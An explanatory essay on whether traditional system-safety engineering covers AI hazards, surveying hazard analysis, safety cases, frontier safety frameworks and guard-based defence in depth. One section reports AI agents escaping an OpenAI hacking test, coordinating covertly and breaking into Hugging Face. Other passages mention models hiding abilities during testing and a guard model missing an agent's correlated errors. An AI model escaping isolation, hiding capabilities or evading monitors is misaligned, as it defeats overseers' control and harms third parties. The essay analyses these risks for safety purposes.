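# Whether existing system-safety methods suffice for the hazards of AI

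## What the claim says and the engineering terms behind it

System safety is the branch of engineering that finds and controls the hazards of a whole system, including its equipment, its software, and the people and organisations that run it, from design to disposal. It was developed for missiles and aircraft, and related methods are now used for nuclear plants and cars. Some practitioners hold that these methods can also handle the hazards of artificial intelligence (AI), and that calling those hazards new is an excuse for weak engineering. Many AI researchers and some safety engineers answer that the newest AI does not meet the conditions the methods rely on. They mean general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which people can use for many tasks the developer never listed.

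Who is right depends a good deal on which methods a speaker means and how much he or she claims for them.

### Where system safety came from

Early aircraft designers worked by trial and error, an approach known as "fly-fix-fly". They built an aircraft using the best knowledge they had, flew it until something went wrong, fixed the fault and flew it again. According to *The History of System Safety*, this worked best with low, slow aircraft and was unsuitable for nuclear weapons or space travel, which had to be safe the first time.

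System safety grew out of the US Air Force's experience with the Atlas F, a liquid-fuelled intercontinental missile. Within eighteen months of the fleet of 71 becoming operational, four missiles blew up in their silos during testing, according to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013). The air force had typically blamed accidents on pilot error, but these missiles had no pilots. Investigators traced a large share of the losses to deficiencies in design, operations and management, and found that problems at the interfaces between parts had gone unnoticed until too late. The discipline that resulted studies how the parts of a system work together. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882*, a standard that dates from the 1960s, made it a procedure in which engineers eliminate hazards where possible and minimise the risk from the rest. The standard aims for "acceptable risk" within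 the limits of cost, time and operational usefulness, not for zero risk, according to the definition reproduced in *System Safety*, an article in the systems engineering reference work SEBoK.

### The usual sequence, with an autopilot as the example

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* divides system safety work into eight elements, several of which concern documentation. In outline, engineers define the system and its use, find the hazards, estimate the risk of each, remove or reduce the hazards, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and then monitor the system in service. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) illustrates a more detailed version of this process with an aircraft autopilot, which contains no AI.

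The engineers begin with what is outside the autopilot: the aeroplane's aerodynamics, the weather, the crew, and the sensors and how often each of them fails. Then they state what the autopilot has to do, such as hold altitude within some range. Makers of self-driving cars use the term "operational design domain" for the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work properly. Khlaaf (2023) points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that a car that drives itself safely on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow. A claim that the car is safe therefore means little until somebody has written down the conditions.

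A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm. For the autopilot, one hazard is the nose pitching down when nobody has commanded it. This is not yet an accident, since a crew at high altitude may recover. It also differs from a failure, which is the inability of a part or system to do what its makers require of it. Engineers search for hazards and their causes using set procedures called hazard analysis. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) lists how each component can fail and what follows. A fault tree starts from one unwanted event and works back through the combinations of faults that could produce it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed the newest of the three methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to frontier AI,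 the most capable general-purpose models of the day, describes it as modelling a system as a hierarchy of controllers that keep the processes below them within limits. An analyst using STPA therefore also looks for cases in which every sensor and line of code works as designed and the autopilot still pushes the nose down at the wrong time.

Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Khlaaf describes the usual index as a simple product:

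risk = probability of the hazardous condition × severity of its consequences

An uncommanded dive can kill everyone on board, so the autopilot's makers must meet the strictest kind of target. Such a dive should be so unlikely that it is not expected to happen even once in the combined service lives of all aircraft of that type.

Designers change the system to meet the target. Civil aviation rules don't allow a single fault to cause a catastrophe, so designers may add a second sensor or a guard (a separate component that checks the autopilot's commands and can block them). These changes create hazards of their own. Bloomfield and Rushby note that if designers add a fire-suppression system to the electronics bay, they must then ask what happens when that system fails. The designers repeat the analysis until its results stop changing.

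Somebody then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The engineers make their argument in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Safe AI* (2022) cites a widely quoted definition close to this one. How much risk is acceptable is partly a value judgement, and Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, observe that the criteria vary by industry and application. If the authorities agree that the aeroplane is safe enough, it goes into service, and its operators report what happens so that engineers can add any hazards they missed to the analysis.

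Bloomfield and Rushby claim that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify the software and its specification against the safety requirements, even though the industry does this mostly with code reviews, automated code checks and testing. They trace the accidents to earlier steps, where people failed to foresee a hazard or wrote requirements that did not cover it. In their example, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, software called MCAS pushed the nose down because of readings from a single faulty sensor, and Boeing had not dealt with the likelihood and danger of that fault. So in the industry with the best record, the method fails where it depends on people foreseeing how and where a system will be used, which is harder with general-purpose models.

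### Random and systematic failures

Nobody can predict when a particular hardware part will fail from wear or radiation, but engineers who have watched thousands of identical parts know how often such failures happen. They record the mean time between failures and use it to calculate how much redundancy helps. Suppose a sensor fails on one flight in a thousand. Two such sensors that fail independently will both fail on about one flight in a million, since 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001.

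Software does not wear out. Khlaaf's example of a software failure is a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same time. The flaw is in the design from the start and causes a failure whenever certain conditions occur. Engineers call such failures systematic, and the car industry's standard ISO 26262 defines them as having a definite cause that only a change in the design, the documentation or something similar can remove. If two computers run the same faulty program on the same inputs, both can fail together, so the one-in-a-million figure no longer holds.

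Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, writes that most software-related losses today come from errors in the requirements, where the program does exactly what its developers intended but that behaviour is unsafe in the plant or aircraft around it. Fixing every coding error would not prevent such losses. A part can therefore be reliable while the system is unsafe. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, repeats Leveson's lesson that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

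Engineers could not measure a failure rate for software as they did for valves, so they used the rigor of its development as a substitute. They give each safety function a safety integrity level, a graded target for how rarely it may fail when called upon, and standards require more rigorous development techniques for stricter targets. Engineers infer from careful development that flaws are rare. This inference is indirect, and it assumes that the people who write the design determine what the product will do.

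Machine-learning failures fit neither the random nor the systematic pattern well. A language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, so its errors can look like the random failures of a worn part. Khlaaf nevertheless classes the resulting harms as systematic. Much of the later argument rests on Khlaaf's observation that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns, but not what it learns. Rigorous work on the code therefore does not determine the model's behaviour, and there is no stock of identical parts with a known failure rate. Redundancy is also less effective, because a second copy of the same model, used to check the first, will probably share many of its mistakes, whereas a second sensor need not share the faults of the first.

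### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that existing methods are enough for AI may mean different things. The strong claim is that the methods suffice as they stand. The moderate claim is that the principles and process suffice but some techniques need extending. The weak claim is that the methods are necessary but not sufficient.

The strong claim appears more often in commentary than in practitioners' main texts. *AI Risk and Engineering Practice*, an unsigned blog post by a writer of unknown profession, responds to articles from April 2023. It asks why people who worry about AI ignore the literature on failures in reactors, weapons and aircraft, and offers interlocks, air gaps and kill switches as the obvious tools. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, calls it "ahistorical" to treat AI as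 an outlier among technologies that have each built a safety discipline, and recommends systematic borrowing from regulators of aircraft and medicines. Neither makes the full claim. The blogger allows that specific lessons may not map directly onto AI, and Kasirzadeh grants that AI poses fundamentally different challenges, though she expects standards to evolve to meet them as they did for aircraft. Versions without such hedges are hard to find in safety engineers' papers.

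The strong claim also faces a difficulty from within the discipline. In her paper on chemical plants and refineries, Leveson argues that the traditional tools, including fault trees, are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. If she is right, those tools already fall short in a computer-controlled plant, even without an AI model. The strong claim can survive her criticism only if "existing methods" includes newer ones such as her own STPA. She keeps the older concern with component failures and adds to it, so the disagreement is about how much the traditional tools cover. A defender of the strong claim still has to say which methods it includes.

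Most of the practitioners' main texts defend the moderate claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, say that the general principles for dependable systems apply to AI as they do to traditional software. They also ask for new hazard-analysis techniques that cover slow, chronic harms as well as sudden ones, and for better tools to check AI outputs from outside. Parsons (2024), in *Safe AI Systems*, a paper for the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, says that system safety practices must adapt. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapt one such practice, STPA, to the analysis of AI. Dobbe's 2022 chapter presents its tools as a starting point and says explicitly that they are not a comprehensive fix.

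Khlaaf is near the edge of this group. She recommends building AI risk assessment on MIL-STD-882E, the current version of the military standard, with a separate assessment for each intended use of a general model. She also names major limits at two of the sequence's central steps. Engineers cannot quantify the failures of machine-learning models as they have for control equipment, which makes it hard to set a tolerable risk. And many of the techniques that give them confidence in ordinary software, such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification), do not work for these models. Whether her view counts as moderate or weak depends on whether the missing techniques can be developed from existing ones. In 2023 she described the machine-learning equivalents as undeveloped or still in development.

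*Engineering a Safer World* is a good example of the weak claim. The essay takes its title from Leveson's best-known book, which it warmly recommends. Its writer modelled the risk of losing control of AI at the UK government's AI Safety Institute in 2024 and now works at the Future of Life Foundation. The essay adopts Leveson's picture of layered control, but its writer thinks AI is special because a capable agent can "act back" on any layer of the control structure, from the monitoring software up to the regulator. A refinery, by contrast, does not try to mislead its inspectors. On this view, the framework is still the right place to start, but the analyst has to add the methods of security engineering, which assume an opponent.

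### Who stands where

The examples show that the two sides are not two separate professions. Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, come closest to fitting entirely on one side. They were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and they describe themselves as "neither AI researchers nor developers". Heidy Khlaaf wrote her paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, and her complaint is partly that AI researchers misapply safety techniques, particularly FMEA.

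On the other side, the strongest collective statement of the difficulty comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts wrote under the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) cites the first full edition's finding that the best available technical approaches offer no quantitative risk estimates or guarantees like those in other safety-critical fields. Yet the same experts called for system-safety approaches. Some AI researchers go further than many safety engineers would. Fearnley and Habli cite Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, as treating AI safety as a special case of safety engineering, and Laura Weidinger and colleagues as wanting safety science to absorb it. Someone can hold these views about where the field belongs and still think the tools are far from ready.

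AI researchers and safety engineers also use different terms. Many AI researchers approach safety through alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. Khlaaf regards this as a confusion. To an engineer, what people intend is a requirement, and safety work begins with the harm a system can do while meeting its requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby call the alignment of opaque models an intractable problem and would have engineers build systems that use AI safely. Fearnley and Habli explain that "safety" in safety science traditionally covers harm to health, property and the environment, while in discussions of AI it has come to include systemic injustice and threats to human existence. People can therefore disagree about whether the existing methods cover AI safety because they are counting different harms.

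Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, who draws on Leveson throughout, is the hardest to place. He thinks system safety offers a blueprint for AI, but he also concludes that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He argues that safety belongs to a whole system in a particular setting, so an engineer has nothing to assess when a model has no particular setting. For many safety-critical uses, he advises building something simpler. On that reading, the methods are good enough to judge a general-purpose model and reject it, but that does not mean they can make it safe.

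## The charge that talk of novelty excuses weak engineering

Heidy Khlaaf has pressed this charge since 2023. According to her AI Now Institute biography, *Heidy Khlaaf*, she has led safety audits of systems from drones to large nuclear power plants, and she led the safety evaluation of Codex, a code-writing model, at OpenAI. She left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit. She argues that AI companies present their products as unprecedented, which lets them skip work that makers of reactors and aircraft have to do. Even if she is right about what the companies do and why, it does not follow that the older methods, properly applied, would make AI safe.

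### Alignment and safety

Khlaaf objects to treating alignment as safety. In engineering, a "system requirement" is a statement of what a system must do to satisfy the intent or needs of the people it serves. Those needs are human values, so she concludes that alignment is one kind of system requirement. Safety is separate, because a system can do exactly what its makers wanted and still cause harm.

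Khlaaf uses an automated driving system to show the difference. A car can meet the requirement to take its passengers to the address they give and still hit a cyclist on the way. Engineers therefore ask what harm the car could do while carrying out its task, and they derive a separate safety requirement from the answer, such as braking when an object comes within a certain distance. Making the car better at finding addresses would not have produced this safety requirement.

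By the same reasoning, a developer whose chatbot has learned to follow its users' wishes closely has made progress on a requirement. Khlaaf thinks developers have been able to "abdicate safety" because they confuse meeting such requirements with safety and treat a system that does what they intended as a safe one. She doesn't count alignment as part of safety at all. A developer may include preventing harm in the intended behaviour, but well-meant specifications still lead to harm that nobody expected, so somebody still has to do the risk assessment.

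Roel Dobbe reached a similar verdict in AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), written after the British government's summit at Bletchley Park. He argues that the safety methods AI companies develop in-house have "little to do with actual safety engineering". His example was OpenAI's "superalignment" team, whose computer scientists used human feedback to make a model's output more acceptable and reliable. Dobbe thinks safety depends on the whole system and its setting, so work on the model alone leaves the sources of harm in place. He also denies that the danger of large models is new. Software becomes unsafe when it grows so complex that nobody understands what it should and should not do, and so nobody can vouch for it. Safety engineers have long called this the "curse of flexibility".

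Alignment researchers mostly study a different harm, which occurs when a system does not pursue the goal its designers intended. Khlaaf's definition can include this harm, because she counts as safety problems both harm from the intent itself and harm from failures to meet it. Her example of such a failure is a faulty implementation, but a model can learn the wrong goal from training code that has no bugs. Engineers can check that a conventional product meets its requirements and then ask what harm it does while meeting them. They often can't check that a trained model meets its requirements because, as Khlaaf herself says, the design does not determine what the model learns. Much alignment research tries to close this gap between the design and what the model learns. Calling alignment a requirement is therefore correct, but it doesn't make the problem smaller, because nobody has a dependable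 way to show that a model meets it.

The disagreement narrows if engineers treat a wrongly specified goal as one more hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, describes this as a well-established hazard. The paper also points to an inconsistency in current hazard analysis, since it is unsettled whether a wrong goal is a hazard in any system or only in a superintelligent one that schemes on purpose. More generally, it finds that it is not yet clear which hazardous events a frontier developer should identify. The engineers' framework can therefore include alignment failures, but there is little agreement on what to record about them.

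### Borrowed words

Khlaaf's complaint about "red teaming" is easier to check. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organisation to find out whether its defenders notice and how they respond. AI developers use the term for probing a language model for harmful outputs and then updating the model. This explores what harm the product might do, but it does not measure how ready the model is to resist an attacker. Khlaaf thinks the developers wanted a different technique, boundary or stress testing, in which engineers feed a system unusual inputs to find unknown ways it can fail. Her objection is mostly to the name, which may lead customers to believe that a model that passed red teaming has withstood an attack.

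She finds the same confusion in proposals for AI bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report problems. Some of these proposals rank harms with DREAD, a scheme that security specialists use to score threats. Security work protects a system from outside threats, so a scheme for rating those threats is a poor guide to the harm the system itself does, which is the concern of safety work. She also notes that DREAD's scores are subjective even by the standards of security work.

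Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, a colleague at the AI Now Institute, take the complaint further in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They call the replacement of established methods and terms with vaguer ones "safety revisionism", and give "safety case" as an example. Engineers are normally given a limit on risk and write the safety case to show that the system stays within it. They think Google DeepMind's framework reversed this order in its reference to a robustness target "based on a safety case".

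A word borrowed from another field does little damage among people who know its meaning has changed. Khlaaf and Myers West have a stronger argument about readers who know only the older meaning, such as military officials responsible for managing risk, who may approve a system because they read more into a term than its new meaning supports. They also describe an effect in the other direction. In a speech in February 2025, the US vice-president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and called instead for building things such as reliable power plants, which are reliable partly because of safety engineering. Khlaaf and Myers West think Vance could separate safety from reliability only because "safety" had come to mean alignment and speculation about what models might do.

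In Christiane Weihe's interview *AI algorithms are unsuitable for safety-critical applications*, Khlaaf applies the argument to paperwork. Weihe asked her about Microsoft training language models to speed up the approval of nuclear plants, and Khlaaf answered that producing highly structured documents for such a plant is "a safety process in itself". The engineers who write them have to work out how one small failure could lead to a larger one. A language model could presumably produce the documents without anyone doing that thinking.

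### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The 2025 paper is mainly about authority. Khlaaf and Myers West go back to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power, and who helped pioneer probabilistic risk analysis. Starr thought experts could estimate the size of a risk, but society had to decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the level that people accept in everyday life. He held that in a democracy the expert's role ended with measuring the risk, and that experts making the decision was a sign of an autocratic society.

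His reason was that people do not simply add up harm. Many would think it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each, although the number of lost days is the same. An official who only multiplies the probability of an accident by the damage leaves out what the public cares about. Starr thought autocracies worked this way and so made decisions about risk almost automatically.

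Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI is now on the wrong side of Starr's line. Governments have not agreed how much risk from AI is tolerable, so AI companies and AI safety organisations have set their own limits, which they justify by citing a race with China and speculative threats to human existence.

It is hard to dispute that the companies write the limits. California's law SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The state therefore enforces rules that the company chose. The European Union's Code of Practice leaves companies less freedom, because it lists criteria that their frameworks must meet. A company can also change its own limits. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped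 its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards and said that it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Khlaaf and Myers West had objected to this reasoning from competition a year earlier.

Khlaaf and Myers West expect the consequences to be mostly military at first. The US Department of Defense set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for defence. By their account, the task force assessed the models' capabilities instead of starting from the department's established safety practice, and its work led to a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Meanwhile, the navy's chief information officer warned that commercial models had inherent security weaknesses and recommended against their operational use. Military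 safety standards can set precedents for civilian ones, and vice versa, so Khlaaf and Myers West fear that weaker standards in defence will spread to policing, energy and border control.

The spread to civilian life is a forecast. Their example of harm already under way is Israeli forces' use of general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications when choosing targets, despite the models' poor accuracy in Arabic. This suggests that armies use undertested AI, but it does not show that they do so because AI researchers changed the meaning of "safety". The appeal to Starr is also awkward for a defence of military standards, since he grouped military organisations with autocratic powers as bodies that put the survival of the regime above the risk to individuals.

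The critics do not agree on the remedy either. In a September 2026 opinion piece for *Nature*, which the AI Now Institute summarises, Khlaaf asks for the independent oversight and serious penalties that apply in aviation and banking. Dobbe rejected certification of frontier models in 2023, arguing that their harms appear only in use. His example was the Peanut Corporation of America, which had a certification system. When tests found salmonella, its chief executive had staff repeat them until one came out negative, and nine people died. Dobbe said it would be no surprise if AI companies also found ways to retest their models, but he gave no example of one doing so. The peanut case is better evidence against letting companies run their own tests, which Khlaaf would also oppose, than against outside oversight.

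### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could hack. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Headlines said the agents had gone rogue. Khlaaf calls this the wrong story in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She says OpenAI had neglected "very basic engineering practices", and that talk of models with autonomy or intent suited the company because it took the blame off OpenAI and made the product look unstoppable. She told Bloomberg that ordinary security engineering would have stopped the attack well before it reached Hugging Face's data.

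Isolation is one of the oldest controls in engineering, and its failure in a case investigated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives her some support. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

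The same findings make it harder to accept Khlaaf's claim that the autonomy does not exist. Whoever designs the isolation needs to know whether the system inside will look for gaps and use them together with hundreds of copies, whatever that behaviour is called. She could be right that the basics would have been enough in July and still be wrong to treat the agents' behaviour as a distraction.

She is equally suspicious of warnings about more powerful models. According to the AI Now Institute, she called Anthropic's announcement of its model Mythos "a marketing post" and said the company should be more open about the evidence. In September 2026 she told CNN that scientific claims about AI killing everyone must be open to disproof, and told *Nature* that she worries far more about AI being unreliable where lives depend on it.

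The demand for disproof suits a scientific hypothesis better than the first step of a hazard analysis. Engineers list a hazard because it could happen and would be serious, and they estimate its probability afterwards. Khlaaf's own 2023 procedure, which sets out a system's conditions and uses by category, requires analysts to consider every category, including those where nobody sees a risk. By contrast, the AI company Cohere's framework, which Stelling and colleagues quote, leaves out risks from autonomous and self-replicating models because studies of them lack "methodological maturity". A safety engineer would normally respond to poor studies of a serious hazard by commissioning better ones.

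### How developers look for hazards

The best evidence of weak practice is in the companies' own documents. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols for managing severe risks, and four more have joined since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve that had done so by December 2025. In these protocols, the companies explain how they will test their models for dangerous abilities and what safeguards they will add.

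Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, examined how frontier AI developers identify hazards. Their safety frameworks mention workshops and exercises with experts, internal discussions and expert forecasting, a list he draws partly from the survey by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson (2025), *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. He found no description of a systematic method, although the international standard for risk management calls for one. A workshop finds whatever hazards its participants happen to think of, whereas an analyst using FMEA or STPA goes through every component, or every control action, in turn. The analyst can still miss things, but a reviewer can go down the list and see what is missing.

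Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 16% on identifying risks, and the best, OpenAI, scored 32%. Nine of the twelve monitor between two and four categories of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and most do not explain their choice. Only Meta and xAI describe concrete scenarios of how harm would occur. None of the companies publishes a probability or severity for its scenarios, so readers cannot see how it would rank them. No company scored above 10% on looking for hazards that nobody has yet identified.

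These scores are for documents, and practice may be better or worse. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for work outside the framework. xAI promised to share evaluation results and then released its model Grok 4 without the usual report. The researchers also scored whether a commitment existed, not how good it was, so a company could earn marks for a badly designed process. SaferAI had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. None of this probably explains why all twelve companies scored near zero on the search for unknown hazards.

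Little had changed by early 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still lists threat modelling, red teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities as the methods that many frameworks share. Several developers had added sections on manipulation, misalignment and models that copy themselves. These additions lengthen the list of known hazards but provide no way to find missing ones. It is unclear whether the newest policies include a systematic search for hazards. Stelling and colleagues' 2025 scores cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic replaced it in February 2026 with version 3.0, a full rewrite. METR's *Published company policies* already lists version 3.4.

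### How much of the charge AI-side critics accept

Stelling and colleagues largely share Khlaaf's view of the companies. They hold AI developers to the standards of aviation and nuclear power, and they find too little independent oversight. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. They also object to phrases such as "may consider", which leave a company free to decide later whether to act.

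Stelling and colleagues disagree with Khlaaf about novelty. They argue that older industries learned much of what they know from accidents, and that AI may not allow this because some of its harms could be irreversible or global and its abilities may grow faster than the safeguards. They also expect strong commercial pressure, though that isn't unique to AI. Finally, unlike a refinery, a model might hide dangerous abilities during testing or get around the restrictions on its use. They conclude that AI may need more precaution than traditional industries, so their argument doesn't support a company that cites novelty as a reason to do less.

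Rumman Chowdhury, who ran Twitter's machine-learning ethics team and now heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, accepts the point about rigour. She told the Hindustan Times in February 2026 (*World lacks rigorous scientific methods to test AI safety*) that the available testing tools are scientifically inadequate and that companies' voluntary commitments do not last when leadership changes. But her remark about tools also counts against the charge, because if the tools are inadequate, a company could be entirely conscientious and still not know whether its model is safe.

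The scores offer a rough way to tell neglect from missing methods. Stelling and colleagues worked out what a company would score if it copied the best practice among its rivals on every criterion. On governance, meaning who decides and who checks, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Most companies are therefore failing to do what a competitor already does, and here the charge of weak engineering, or at least weak management, holds up well. On analysing and evaluating risk, the same company would score only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that this work may need practices still in development. The search for unknown hazards is harder to classify. Other industries have established procedures for it, but no framework describes using one, so the scores cannot show whether they would work on a frontier model.

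## The case for making the system safe around an untrusted model

Safety engineers who criticize AI developers also propose treating the AI model as untrustworthy and making the system around it safe. Bloomfield and Rushby argued for this in a two-page position paper in October 2025, nine months after their critique of AI safety frameworks. They distinguish "safe AI", which means making the model itself trustworthy, from "safe use of AI", which means building a system that does no harm even when the model goes wrong. Engineers tend to shift from safe use to safe AI as AI takes over more of a system, and Bloomfield and Rushby think they should do the opposite.

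They reason that testing is never enough for a critical system, because engineers also need to know how it works, how it fails and why it has the properties that safety depends on. Engineers can know these things about conventional software, but nobody yet knows them about a trained model. A developer can train a model to behave better and see that it does, but cannot explain why it will keep behaving well on untested inputs.

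The software engineer Jeffrey Snover came to a similar view after a workshop at MIT on Leveson's approach to safety. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, he compares a model with a hard disk. Nobody can tell from a disk's data sheet whether it is safe. A hospital that keeps its only copy of patient records on one disk has an unsafe system, but copying the records to three distant data centres may make the system safe with the same type of disk. Snover is comfortable calling an AI system safe if it can only label a picture "hot dog" or "not hot dog", however capable the model. He would not say the same if that model recommended diagnoses in a rural emergency room with no doctor checking them.

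The hot dog example also shows that this kind of safety limits a system's usefulness. The system is harmless because it can do almost nothing, but companies buy general-purpose models for their wide range of abilities.

*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a Chinese paper on technical vocabulary, adopts Bloomfield and Rushby's distinction and says that assurance should cover the deployed system, its operating conditions and whoever owns the risk.

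### From perception to agents

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the amount of assurance that engineers can get depends on how much of the system is conventional engineering and how much is AI. They describe four kinds of system along this continuum.

A self-driving car is at one end. AI recognises what is on the road, and much of the rest is traditional engineering. Ordinary safety principles apply here much as they do elsewhere, provided that engineers treat the AI as a black box, a component whose workings they cannot see, and check it from outside while the car is running. Khlaaf's requirement that a car brake when something comes too close is a suitable job for a guard. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, and the guard takes half a second to react. The distance the car needs to stop is

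20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 10 + 25 = 35 metres

so the guard brakes if there is a stationary obstacle within 35 metres. Engineers can check every line of a program this simple. It does not need to know how to drive or why the AI chose its speed. But something has to tell the guard that there is an obstacle, and this is difficult without AI. The guard may therefore depend on a second AI component, which Bloomfield and Rushby accept if it is diverse, meaning different enough from the first to make different mistakes.

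The next category is systems that engineers build for one purpose with the help of AI, such as logistics software. The AI does more of the work, but because the purpose is fixed, engineers can list the possible harms, quantify them and work out how dependable the system has to be. If the software schedules blood deliveries to hospitals, for example, they can decide how often a late delivery would be tolerable and design for that figure. To argue that the system is safe, they do not have to rely on general claims about how good the AI is. They must still consider accidents caused by the complexity of the whole system, in which no part is broken.

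In the third kind of system, AI provides most of the functions and the rest is a thin wrapper. A company might, for example, build a customer-service assistant on another company's language model. Its engineers then have to deal with the general faults of the model as well as the hazards of their own application. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that they cannot reliably put the protections inside the model through further training or written instructions, as people often expect them to. By their account, everything a language model produces is a "hallucination", since otherwise it would merely search its training data. Further training teaches the model to suppress the harmful and useless hallucinations, but imperfectly, because there are huge numbers of defects and each one is rare. Removing a hundred of them may hardly change the overall rate of failure.

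Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that nobody can assure a system built around an untrusted model without some form of external checking. Conventional software can do the checking for some tasks. If an AI model writes a school timetable, a short program can check whether two classes are in the same room at the same time. For other tasks, engineers can run several copies of the model on slightly different inputs, such as job applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and look for bias in the answers. Often, though, the checker will have to be another AI model.

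The far end is a generic language model with a set of instructions and the ability to act, for instance by pressing buttons on a screen or making travel reservations step by step. People use such agents to write software, answer customers, do research and do almost anything else a person does at a computer. Bloomfield and Rushby offer the least help with these agents. They say that a correct result is hard to specify and hard to check for, and most of their advice is a call for research.

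### How much safety a guard adds

The general method is defence in depth. Engineers first partition the system so that a fault in the AI cannot spread and its commands can reach the outside world only through a guard. The guard applies a rule about what is unsafe. If it cannot decide, the system falls back to a safe state; for example, a car pulls over and stops. Further layers that work in different ways catch some of what the guard misses, so that no single failure causes an accident.

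An invented example shows how much this can achieve and what it relies on. Suppose that an AI agent takes an unsafe action once in every 1,000 actions and that a guard misses one unsafe action in 100. If the two fail independently, the proportion of actions that are unsafe and get through is

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. Neither component is very good, but the system is a hundred times safer than the agent alone.

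Now suppose that the guard is a language model that learned from much the same text as the agent. It still catches 99 of every 100 unsafe actions in the collection its makers put together for testing. But the unsafe actions that this agent takes are mostly ones that look harmless to both models, and the guard misses 30 in 100 of those:

0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003

Three in 10,000 actions are now unsafe and get past the guard, which is thirty times the rate the engineers expected. If the agent takes a million actions a day, 300 unsafe ones will get through instead of 10.

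The makers' test would have given no warning of this. To find the true figure, engineers have to test the guard on the agent's own mistakes. Collecting a hundred such mistakes would take about 100,000 actions, and somebody would have to recognise each mistake without the guard's help. If the agent were a thousand times safer, it would take about 100 million actions. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that engineers cannot validate the assumption that two components fail independently. The paper's approach therefore can't rely on multiplying the two failure rates. Diversity is a reason to expect some improvement, but it doesn't show how much.

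Defence in depth is best known from the nuclear power industry, where engineers arrange layers in sequence, each limiting how far an incident can go. They may install some pumps that run on electricity and others that run on steam so that a power cut does not stop them all. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recommends the general principles for frontier AI but finds that many of the specific measures do not carry over well. One reason is that software can fail in more varied ways than a reactor. It is also hard to identify an equivalent of the steam pump because the leading language models learn from overlapping text by similar methods.

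Many AI researchers also accept the need for several layers of protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that defence in depth is warranted because no single safety technique is reliable enough, and examines whether different techniques are likely to fail together. It notes that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core principles. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether to use several layers than about whether work on the model should be one of the main ones.

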